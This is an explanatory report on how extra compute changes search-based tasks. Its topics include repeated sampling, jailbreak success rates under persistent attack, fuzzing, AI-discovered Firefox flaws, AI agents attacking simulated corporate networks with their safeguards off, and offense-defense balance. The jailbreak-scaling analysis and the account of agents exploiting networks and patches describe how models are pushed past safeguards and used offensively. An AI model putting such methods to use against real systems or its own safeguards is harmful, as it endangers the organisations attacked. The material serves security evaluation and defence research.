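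Repeated attempts helped some very weak models. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems on the first try and 7.1% within 10,000 attempts. The eight Pythia models solved none of them in 10,000 attempts, possibly because their training text contained less code. When *p* is zero, or close enough to it, more attempts don't help, and improvement requires changing something else.

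Many cheap attempts can cost less than one expensive attempt. On the software faults, Brown and colleagues compared five tries by the DeepSeek model with one try by each of two stronger models:

| Model | Attempts per fault | Faults fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

With equal inference compute, a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters solved more school-level maths problems than the 70-billion version, but the larger model almost always did better on programming contests.

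Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the shape of these curves in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially with k, as the formula predicts. They confirmed this on 128 maths problems and 159 harmful requests from jailbreak tests. But across the whole set, the average share of problems still unsolved falls more slowly, as a power law, k^(−b).

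The hardest problems cause the difference. After *k* attempts, the model has solved most problems whose *p* is well above 1/k, so the unsolved ones are mainly those with a smaller *p*. If the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share with *p* below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b). Halving the unsolved share then takes twice as many attempts if b = 1, but about ten times as many if b = 0.3. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears if and only if the density has this form near zero.

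Llama 3 8B had no such tail in the jailbreak data. Attackers broke it on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so the share of requests it still resisted fell faster than any power law would predict. The average success rate of a single attack is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. Two models with the same average can differ greatly in how many requests they still resist after 10,000 attempts if one has many requests with a *p* near zero.

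A developer can estimate this risk without making all 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the single-attempt success rates and calculated *b* from the curve. On artificial data with a known answer, this took 100 to 10,000 times less compute than measuring the power law directly.

Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the catch-up result of Fogelson and colleagues also applies to extra attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time, while one with 10 attempts succeeds only 10% of the time. If they instead have 10,000 and 1,000 attempts, both almost always succeed.

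### When nobody can tell which attempt worked

Extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise a success. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of answers per problem from 100 to 10,000 on a set of maths problems, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they selected a final answer automatically, either by taking the most common one or by using a second model to score them, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

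*Unit tests* are short automatic checks that a program produces the expected output, but a wrong program sometimes passes them. To measure how often this happens, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, ran a larger, hidden set of tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests.

If each attempt produces a correct program with probability *r* and a wrong program that passes with probability *w*, then a developer who keeps trying until something passes ends up with a correct program with probability

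r / (r + w)

With r = 10% and w = 2.5%, the limit is 80%. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so no amount of compute raises it. Weaker models had more wrong programs among those that passed, and several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with an infinite budget.

Extra attempts can do harm when a wrong answer has bad consequences. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed the tests a penalty, which they varied from 0 to 8. When the penalty was above 0, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they treated compute as free, and for some weak models it was zero. Problems that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

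Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open how tests written by a model would change the results. The limit disappears when the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as with programs that verify formal mathematical proofs.

An attacker looking for a flaw in software can often check an attack reliably by running it on a copy of the program. Someone who only reports a suspected flaw may leave the checking to others. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), open-source projects had until recently been receiving AI-written reports that looked plausible but were wrong. Anyone could generate such a report with little effort, but maintainers had to spend a lot of time answering it.

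### More machines and fewer new bugs

For years, the main brute-force method for finding software flaws has been *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of partly random inputs to the software under test and records which ones make it crash. By the time of Böhme and Falk's 2020 study, *Fuzzing*, Google had been running fuzzers continuously on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other projects.

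Researchers ran two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. The number of new bugs rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of machines. If doubling the machines finds one more bug, finding a second takes another doubling. For some programs, adding machines helped even less. On Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines reached no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did.

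The same formula as before, added up over all the bugs, helps to explain this. If a random input triggers bug *i* with probability p_i, the expected number of different bugs found after *n* inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Suppose one bug appears once in a thousand inputs, another once in ten thousand, a third once in a hundred thousand, and so on. Testing ten times as many inputs then finds about one more bug.

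Finding a known bug again takes much less computing power than finding a new one. Böhme and Falk conclude that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. This result is close to an assumption, since they simulated extra machines by dividing their recorded times by the number of machines. Real machines lose some time coordinating, so finding new bugs probably takes more computing power than they estimate.

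The returns are not always smooth. A long run on LibXML2, a library for reading structured text files, showed two phases, each close to a straight line on the logarithmic scale, with a sudden increase in the amount of code reached. A fuzzer can apparently reach a new part of a program and start finding things faster again.

In a hypothetical case from Böhme and Falk, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find another five in a month, and might find fewer even then.

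### What AI models found in Firefox

Mozilla had long used fuzzing on its browser, Firefox. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security flaws, according to The Decoder, up from the previous record of 76, set in March. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of them in Firefox 150. Mozilla's own staff and tools found another 111, about a third of them also with Mythos and the rest with other AI models and older methods such as fuzzing. Outsiders reported the remaining 41.

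PPC Land reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Few of the flaws would have been enough on their own to take over a computer, because an attacker usually has to take control of the process that displays a web page and then escape the *sandbox*, which isolates that process from the rest of the system.

Several features of the work suggest a better method. A language model can read the source code, identify a possible flaw and write an input to test for it, whereas a fuzzer mostly has to find the right input by chance. A model may fairly easily find a flaw by reading the code even if only one random input in a trillion would trigger it. Under Böhme and Falk's law, going from dozens of fixes to hundreds without a better method would have required vastly more machines.

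The model also had a reliable way to identify bug reports that were plausible but wrong. A daily.dev summary says Mozilla built the system on its existing fuzzing infrastructure, and that the model could write and run reproducible tests to confirm real bugs and dismiss false ones.

The number of runs also mattered. Mozilla ran many jobs in parallel, each aimed at a particular area of the code, and used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, before Mythos. The April figures do not separate the effects of the new model, the testing system and the number of runs. More training compute may also have helped Mythos get better at reading code, in which case some of the improvement in method came from scale. But a fuzzer given the same hardware would not have learned to read code, so these results are not evidence that scaling compute alone is enough.

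A better method may not end diminishing returns. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, by AISLE, a security company with a commercial interest in the question, argues that each better tool exposes a new group of flaws that earlier tools could not reach, and that the supply of flaws is finite but nowhere near exhausted.

A later Firefox release is consistent with this. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, a Turkish news report, says the version released on 27 October 2026 fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them of high severity. OpenAI reported 41 of the flaws, including 34 credited to its Codex Security agent. The total is not comparable with earlier ones because Mozilla used to group many internally found bugs into one record and now files each separately. Some of the flaws may also be in new code. Still, six months after the April fixes, another company's tools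 were finding serious flaws that Mozilla had not yet fixed.

### Fixes that help attackers

A fix to open-source software shows attackers where the flaw was. Until users install the update, an attacker only has to rediscover a known bug, which takes less searching than finding a new one.

Epoch AI tested this with GLM 5.3, an openly available language model. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox*, a Russian news report, says the researchers gave the model published changes to Firefox's code, including fixes that many users had not yet installed. The model built working attacks on six Firefox versions, released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each took 12 to 48 hours, and individual trials cost about $1,000 in compute. The researchers worked in a controlled environment they had set up, so a real attack could take longer or fail.

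Mozilla is adapting. Thomas explains in *Firefox*, a French news article, that it plans to schedule some fixes by layer of defence, so that clues about successive layers are less likely to be available at the same time. It also keeps some tests secret until users have the update, because a test can reveal how to trigger a flaw.

An example with two layers suggests why this could work. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of getting past each layer without a clue to it and a 50% chance with one. An attacker with clues to both layers has a 25% chance of getting through. With a clue to only one, the chance is 0.5%, so the attacker needs fifty times as many attempts, on average, for the same number of successes.

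### When both sides search harder

Attackers and defenders can use the same tools to find flaws, so better tools do not obviously favour either. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both increase their investment. In their model, a system has *N* flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. An attacker who makes an effort of *A* against a defender's *D*, neither more than *N*, can expect to end up with

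A · (N − D) / N

flaws that the defender has missed. These are *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the people who would have to fix them. The first factor is the number the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has not found. The table shows the result for ten flaws when the two sides make equal efforts.

| Effort by each side | Share missed by the defender | Attacker's expected zero-days |
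|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides increase their effort, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. At low effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of the flaws it finds. The defender has found nearly all the flaws once effort is high. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops leaves no gap in the line.

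In the model's simplest version, effort finds flaws at a constant rate, which Böhme and Falk's results contradict. Combining the model with their results changes its predictions for the middle of the process. If both sides run the same fuzzer, their searches amount to one larger search, and the attacker's zero-days are the bugs that this larger search finds but the defender's own search misses. Under the logarithmic law, the number of zero-days depends only on the ratio of the attacker's number of machines to the defender's, much as the chances of winning depended on a ratio in the board-game experiments.

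In the Google example, a hundredfold increase in machines finds five bugs, or about 0.75 per doubling. An attacker with as many machines as the defender can expect to find about 0.75 zero-days, and this stays the same if both sides have ten times as many. A defender with ten times the attacker's machines cuts this to about 0.1. If both sides grow equally, neither gains an advantage until the rare bugs start to run out, so reaching the defensive phase in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model by fuzzing alone may take an enormous amount of compute. A method that finds rare bugs more easily could reach it with much less.

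Whether defenders reach that phase also depends on how many of the same flaws they and attackers find. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that this overlap is likely to be small, so a defender's search removes few of the flaws an attacker could use. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this for low levels of effort, but add that highly optimised tools may overlap more than people do in the flaws they find. That would help the defender, since an attacker can no longer use a flaw once it is fixed.

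The model also assumes that no new flaws appear and that the defender can fix each flaw as soon as it finds it. But in practice, developers keep adding code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. The delay between a fix's release and its installation also gives attackers time for the kind of attack that GLM 5.3 built for about $1,000.

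## AI agents against defended computer networks

An intruder who finds a flaw in one program still has to move from machine to machine and gain wider permissions to take control of an organisation, which often takes many hours. AI *agents*, language models that can run commands and act on the results, can now do much of this without human help. The most detailed public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests agents on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built only for practice attacks.

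AISI limits how many tokens an agent may read and write in each run. Raising the limit for the same model changes only compute. Newer models usually differ in training method and data as well as training compute, so comparing them with older models at the same limit doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Equal token limits also don't guarantee equal inference compute, since each token takes more calculation in a larger model.

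### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking full control of it, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete the steps in order. AISI scores each run by the number of steps completed, but tells the agent only whether it has finished the whole attack.

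In April 2026, AISI reported results with up to 100 million tokens per run. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 runs. Both had the same token limit, so the average gain of six steps came from the newer model.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Ten runs are too few to measure small differences. Two equally good versions that finished nine of twenty runs between them would still differ by three or more over a third of the time, by chance. But the later version probably was better, because it also finished 3 of 10 runs on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had never completed.

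More models have caught up since. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 almost complete The Last Ones. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a joint American and British test in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished 1 of 10 runs. Moonshot later made Kimi K3 *open-weight*, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it.

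### More tokens for the same model

AISI found that no model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. The models tested therefore needed a large budget to finish, but a large budget was not enough for the weaker ones.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the curve of steps against tokens flattens by calculating how fast each of five models' average scores was still rising as the budget grew from 50 million to 100 million tokens. GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview had levelled off.

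The two models probably levelled off for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the chain. Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, and a run that completes all 32 steps cannot improve further. The earlier version was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to keep improving with more.

McFadyen and colleagues set a low bar for "still improving": a gain of one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On this range, that is about a tenth of a step when the budget doubles from 50 million to 100 million tokens, so one extra step in a single run is enough to meet it. The curves therefore show that extra tokens still help several models, but not that they help much near the limit.

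Extra compute had a clearer effect on AISI's shorter tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single system. All ten models tested on 71 such tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the same model also solved the sixth on every attempt, so this gain came from compute alone.

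Larger token budgets help much less with other kinds of work. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems, the average score rose by only 0.3 percentage points. They allowed more than one answer per run, so some of the gains on other tests may come from trying again rather than working longer on one answer.

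Buying more runs of a weaker model may not help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek got less far than Sonnet 4.5, and repeated runs do not help with a step DeepSeek cannot do.

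### Doubling times

AISI measures progress between models with a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. It defines length by how long a human expert would take and usually requires success 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. If the best models' horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

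2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tasks were too easy to measure its limit.

These estimates hold the token limit fixed but, like Epoch AI's index, do not separate better training methods from more training compute. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis of the short tasks, newer models could solve more of the tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on those they could solve. The analysis does not show what caused these improvements.

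The doubling time also depends on the token limit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that AISI's more recent estimate is 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens per task, compared with 67 to 91 days at the lower limit. At the midpoints of these ranges, 45 and 79 days, the ratio between the two horizons doubles about every 105 days, since 1/45 − 1/79 is approximately 1/105. The same twentyfold increase in tokens therefore lengthens the horizon by a larger factor with each new generation of models.

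The progress cannot be divided neatly between inference compute and better models, because the benefit of each depends on the other. An old model that gets stuck early gains little from a larger token budget, while a new model with a small budget runs out of tokens on long tasks it could otherwise complete. Similarly, in chess, AlphaZero's rating rose more than Stockfish's with extra thinking time.

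The estimates are uncertain because only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI timed human experts on just over a third of all the tasks, relying on estimates for the rest. The February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, so it does not depend on a single result. Progress is also uneven, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

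### What an undefended range leaves out

The Last Ones contains planted weaknesses. Nobody monitors the network, no security software tries to stop the agent, and actions that would set off an alarm at a real company have no consequences. AISI said in April that it could not tell from its results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The missing alarms matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting a security team, which then removes the intruder. An agent that would otherwise always finish would do so only 19% of the time (0.95^32). With a 10% chance of an alert per step, it would finish 3% of the time.

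Monitoring can also change how much extra compute helps an attacker, because each failed attempt is another chance to be noticed. Extra tokens would still help an agent that used them to plan more carefully before acting, but they could hurt one that used them to act more often. The curves from The Last Ones do not separate these two uses, so they may overstate how much compute would help against an alert defender.

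### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and announced the first results on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research areas; encrypted or signed internal traffic; a dedicated machine for administrators; and automated protection on individual computers. AISI did not plant a route through the network, and it told the agents only to take administrative control of the research area.

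OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

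| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately planted route | Yes | No |
| Agent's starting position | Inside the network | Partly inside, through a set-up error |
| Automated protection on computers | No | Yes |
| Security team that responds | No | No |
| Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | Nearly all steps | No successful run |

GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed one range but failed the other, which suggests that hardening a network works, at least against a given model. But the protection lasted only until the next generation of models, which arrived within months.

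The Astra models got further than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a larger token budget does not seem to explain why. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens, less than AISI allows on The Last Ones. It took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more token-efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with a much larger budget, and these results do not show how much of the Astra models' advantage came from extra training compute.

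An error in the set-up made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended by letting the agents reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login details. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most companies now depend on. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

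In other respects, the results may understate what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and says that better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance could all improve them. But AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against helping with attacks, which an ordinary user would have to get around first.

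### Defenders who respond

Zero Energy is a well-defended but static opponent. Its protection software could react to the agents, but only in ways set in advance. No person or AI system investigated the attack, cut off a machine or changed the defences while it was under way. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as warning that the results provide no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

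Tests of how well models avoid detection give some reason to think a responding defender would make a difference. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on small, separate challenges:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and using software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found almost no change in the skill that matters most when a defender is watching, while the two attacking skills reached the top of the scale. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, so the two organisations evidently use the word for different levels of protection.

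Few experiments include a defender that fights back during the attack. In one series of twenty, AI agents imitating five known hacking groups faced AI defenders on two simulated networks, one for a company and one for a military force. The results depended heavily on the network. In each of the ten experiments on the company network, the attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines, despite monitoring software and defenders that could act. An active AI defender therefore does not guarantee safety, though losing two machines is a much smaller failure than losing the whole network.

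Defenders who respond to intrusions could also take advantage of the time an attack takes. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A team that noticed the intrusion within an hour and disconnected the affected machines could have stopped it, but a team that reviewed its alerts the next morning would have been too late. If later models keep getting faster, defenders will have to respond faster to keep the same chance of stopping an attack.

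Defences also fail outside simulations. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* says the company detected them almost instantly with help from its own AI agents.

### Whether AI helps defenders more

Researchers who have asked whether AI favors cyber attackers or defenders overall have mostly concluded that there is no single answer. CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collected nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then asked how advances in AI would change each one. It found that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the balance will vary from tool to tool and that governments can influence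 it through decisions about research and deployment.

The main argument that defenders have the advantage is that they can practice before an attack. A company can run an agent against a copy of its network as often as it likes and close each route the agent finds. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and at that price a hundred practice attacks would cost about $17,000. A real attacker has fewer chances to experiment and may be caught and lose access after a mistake. As with software flaws, the defender benefits more if both sides' agents tend to find the same routes.

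Defenders may also get the best models first. AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability. A developer can use that gap to give trusted defenders access to a model before attackers can download an equivalent without safeguards. But the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so defenders now have less time to prepare. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027.

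RAND's January 2026 report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), also stresses preparation. It suggests that the US military look for ways to use AI for cyber resilience, which broadly means being able to keep operating during an attack and recover afterwards. Better defensive tools don't help an organisation that doesn't invest in them. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's article predicts that AI will offer attackers opportunities in the short term and give defenders the advantage in the long term.

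*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer 2026), a second RAND publication, makes the strongest argument that AI will help attackers. It argues that a shortage of human experts is the main reason cyberattacks have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease this shortage. An attacker who once needed a skilled team for each target could then attack many at once by buying more compute. Each attack might be no better, but defenders would face more of them.

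Defenders, too, can use AI to replace scarce experts, but after finding a weakness they still have to install the fix without interrupting the business, and some old systems cannot be fixed. The NCSC advises organisations to repair weaknesses within hours rather than days and to take offline any internet-facing system that they cannot update or monitor. Haigh acknowledges that none of this advice is new, which suggests that many organisations have not followed it. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

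The long-term advantage for defenders therefore depends on whether organisations act on what their own agents find. A company with a capable security team can use extra compute to close attack routes and respond faster. If a company neither changes nor monitors its network, the undefended ranges are a better guide to how an attacker would fare, and larger compute budgets and newer models have both helped attackers on those ranges.

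## Hidden information, deception and data that go out of date

A security team that monitors its network can miss an intruder whose activity looks exactly like an employee's. Analysing the same records faster won't help if they contain no difference between the two. Armies face the same problem when they look for a hidden enemy, who often tries to mislead them too.

### Ten vehicles among ninety decoys

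Suppose an army parks 10 real vehicles among 90 decoys that look the same as the real ones to every enemy sensor. An analyst who picks any one of the hundred has a 10% chance of being right, and a supercomputer studying the same pictures can do no better, however long it runs, because the pictures contain no difference between real vehicles and decoys.

A new sensor can change this. Suppose it detects heat and flags 90% of the real vehicles but only 10% of the decoys. That is 9 of the 10 real vehicles and 9 of the 90 decoys, so half of the flagged targets are real. Hitting all ten real vehicles used to take 100 missiles, but now 18 will hit nine of them.

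If there are *R* real vehicles and *D* decoys, and the sensor is *L* times as likely to flag a real vehicle as a decoy, the chance that a flagged vehicle is real is

P = R / (R + D/L)

With perfect decoys, *L* is 1 and *P* is 10%. Extra compute can raise *L* if the data contain a clue that earlier analysis missed, such as a slightly misshapen shadow. Once the analysis has used every clue, only new information can raise *L* further. Information theorists have proved more generally that no calculation on data can increase the information the data contain about something else, a result called the data processing inequality.

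The owner of the vehicles can counter the heat sensor by putting out nine times as many decoys, 810 in all, which brings *P* back down to 10%. Fitting the original 90 decoys with heaters has the same effect, because it returns *L* to 1.

### AI on the hiding side

RAND's January 2026 report on AI and war, by Burdette and six colleagues, recommends that the US military use AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report's chapter on hiding and finding argues that AI may thicken the fog of war, even though it speeds up the analysis of satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. The report calls AI systems that plan deception "fog of war machines". They could direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, move troops while no satellite can see them, generate fake radio traffic, and reveal some real forces when that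 would add to the confusion.

Military deception often depended on talented amateurs, as with the phantom armies that helped disguise the plans for D-Day. Software could plan such deceptions continuously, looking for the most confusing moves for a given budget. Compute would then help the side that is hiding, too. The past successes show that deception can work, but not that software would do it better than a gifted person.

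Edward Geist, one of the report's authors, had already argued this in War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019), where he and Blumenthal wrote that technologies of misdirection appeared to be winning. The 2026 chapter therefore develops an existing view more than it independently confirms one. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) takes a more balanced position, which it calls "find and fool". It holds that AI is better and much faster than people at finding objects in a cluttered background, but that an enemy can fool it in various ways.

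Some deception already targets data directly. The Strategy Bridge's *Sorting Through the Noise* describes ships whose positions in tracking data were false. A program that predicted the ships' course from those positions would only reach the wrong answer faster, but a satellite photograph of the right area could show that the positions were false.

### Whether combining sensor data is too hard

ScienceBlog also reports the RAND chapter's mathematical argument that information fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture, is *NP-hard*. Every known method for solving all cases of an NP-hard problem exactly takes explosively more time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists think no method avoids this. RAND concludes that no amount of processing power guarantees an answer soon enough to matter.

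Part of fusion is deciding which sightings are of the same object. If two radars each report 20 aircraft, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to pair the reports. A standard algorithm finds the best pairing almost instantly without trying them all. But with three or more radars, the general problem is NP-hard.

But NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case. Chess and Go, extended to boards of any size, are at least as hard, and programs play both far better than people because a good move is usually enough. A tracking program that matches nearly all sightings correctly may also be good enough for a commander. The worst case matters more when an enemy can arrange decoys to produce it, much as an attacker searches for inputs that fool an image classifier. But the enemy would have to find such an arrangement and then set it up on the ground.

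Fusion can help the finder a great deal. RAND concluded in 2022 that combining different kinds of sensor, image resolutions and sampling rates reduces the risk from attacks designed to hide objects from military AI. The formula above suggests why. If a second sensor is as good as the heat sensor and makes its errors independently, *L* rises from 9 to 81, and a vehicle that both sensors flag is real 90% of the time. To get *P* back to 10% by numbers alone, the hider would need 7,290 decoys. The hider could instead build decoys that fool both sensors, but each added kind of sensor makes this harder. RAND also found that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective than inputs designed to fool a model.

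The hardness argument is separate from the one about missing information. With perfect decoys, the calculation takes one line, but the analyst is still stuck at 10%. ScienceBlog reports that RAND also makes the simpler point that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. The missing-information argument is the stronger of the two because it holds however easy the calculation is.

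### Why commanders would still delegate

According to ScienceBlog, RAND expects *mission command* to persist, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. It doesn't expect a very capable AI at headquarters to direct every unit, or swarms of capable machines to operate without a headquarters. Forward units and headquarters each have information the other lacks. AI can help each use its own information, but that doesn't give it the other's.

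Better communications could reduce this difference, since a unit that sent everything it saw to headquarters would know little that headquarters didn't. The case for delegation is therefore strongest where the enemy can jam or delay messages.

In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) also expects mission command to survive but thinks AI will change how it works. Staff officers now collect, compare and interpret reports by hand, one stage after another, and machines would take over much of this. The book's foreword calls for systems that "expose uncertainty". An officer who sees only that a vehicle has been flagged may fire, but could wait for a second sensor if the system also showed that the vehicle had only a 50% chance of being real.

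### Why bluffing has to be random

Games offer a more controlled test, because researchers know what each player can see. Suppose Ann is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand, and Ben doesn't know which. The pot holds $100. Ann may bet another $100, and Ben must then either fold, which gives her the pot, or match the bet and see her hand. If she doesn't bet, the better hand takes the pot.

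If Ann bets only when she has the winning hand, Ben learns to fold, and she collects $50 a round on average. If she always bets, Ben learns to call. She then collects $200 half the time and loses $100 the other half, which again averages $50.

Ann does better by betting with every winning hand and a random half of the losing ones, so that one bet in three is a bluff. When Ben calls, he gains $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest of the time, which averages zero, the same as folding. Ann collects $75 a round on average, whatever he does.

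Ben could watch thousands of rounds and analyse them on a supercomputer without finding anything to exploit. If Ann instead bluffed with every second losing hand, he could work out when the next bluff was due. Randomness protects her even against an adaptive opponent who knows her strategy. Perfect play in chess doesn't require randomness, because both players can see the whole board.

### From poker to Stratego

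Hidden cards held back poker programs for some time, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of AI in games. The programs DeepStack and Libratus then beat some of the strongest human players one-on-one. In 2019, Pluribus beat top players at six-player poker.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the most successful earlier methods needed more computation as hidden information grew, so they worked only when there was little of it. In Texas hold'em poker, each player has two hidden cards, which make 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. A player finds out what an enemy piece is only when it fights, and until then has to guess from how it moves.

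DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play and by 2022 had reached the all-time top three on Gravon, an online games platform. The best human players were still stronger. Sokota and colleagues then built a program called Ataraxos, which learned from much less play:

| | DeepNash (2022) | Ataraxos (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of compute | Millions of dollars | A few thousand dollars |
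| Self-play games | About 5 billion | 163 million |
| Search during play | No | Yes |
| Result against people | Top three on Gravon | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against a four-time world champion |
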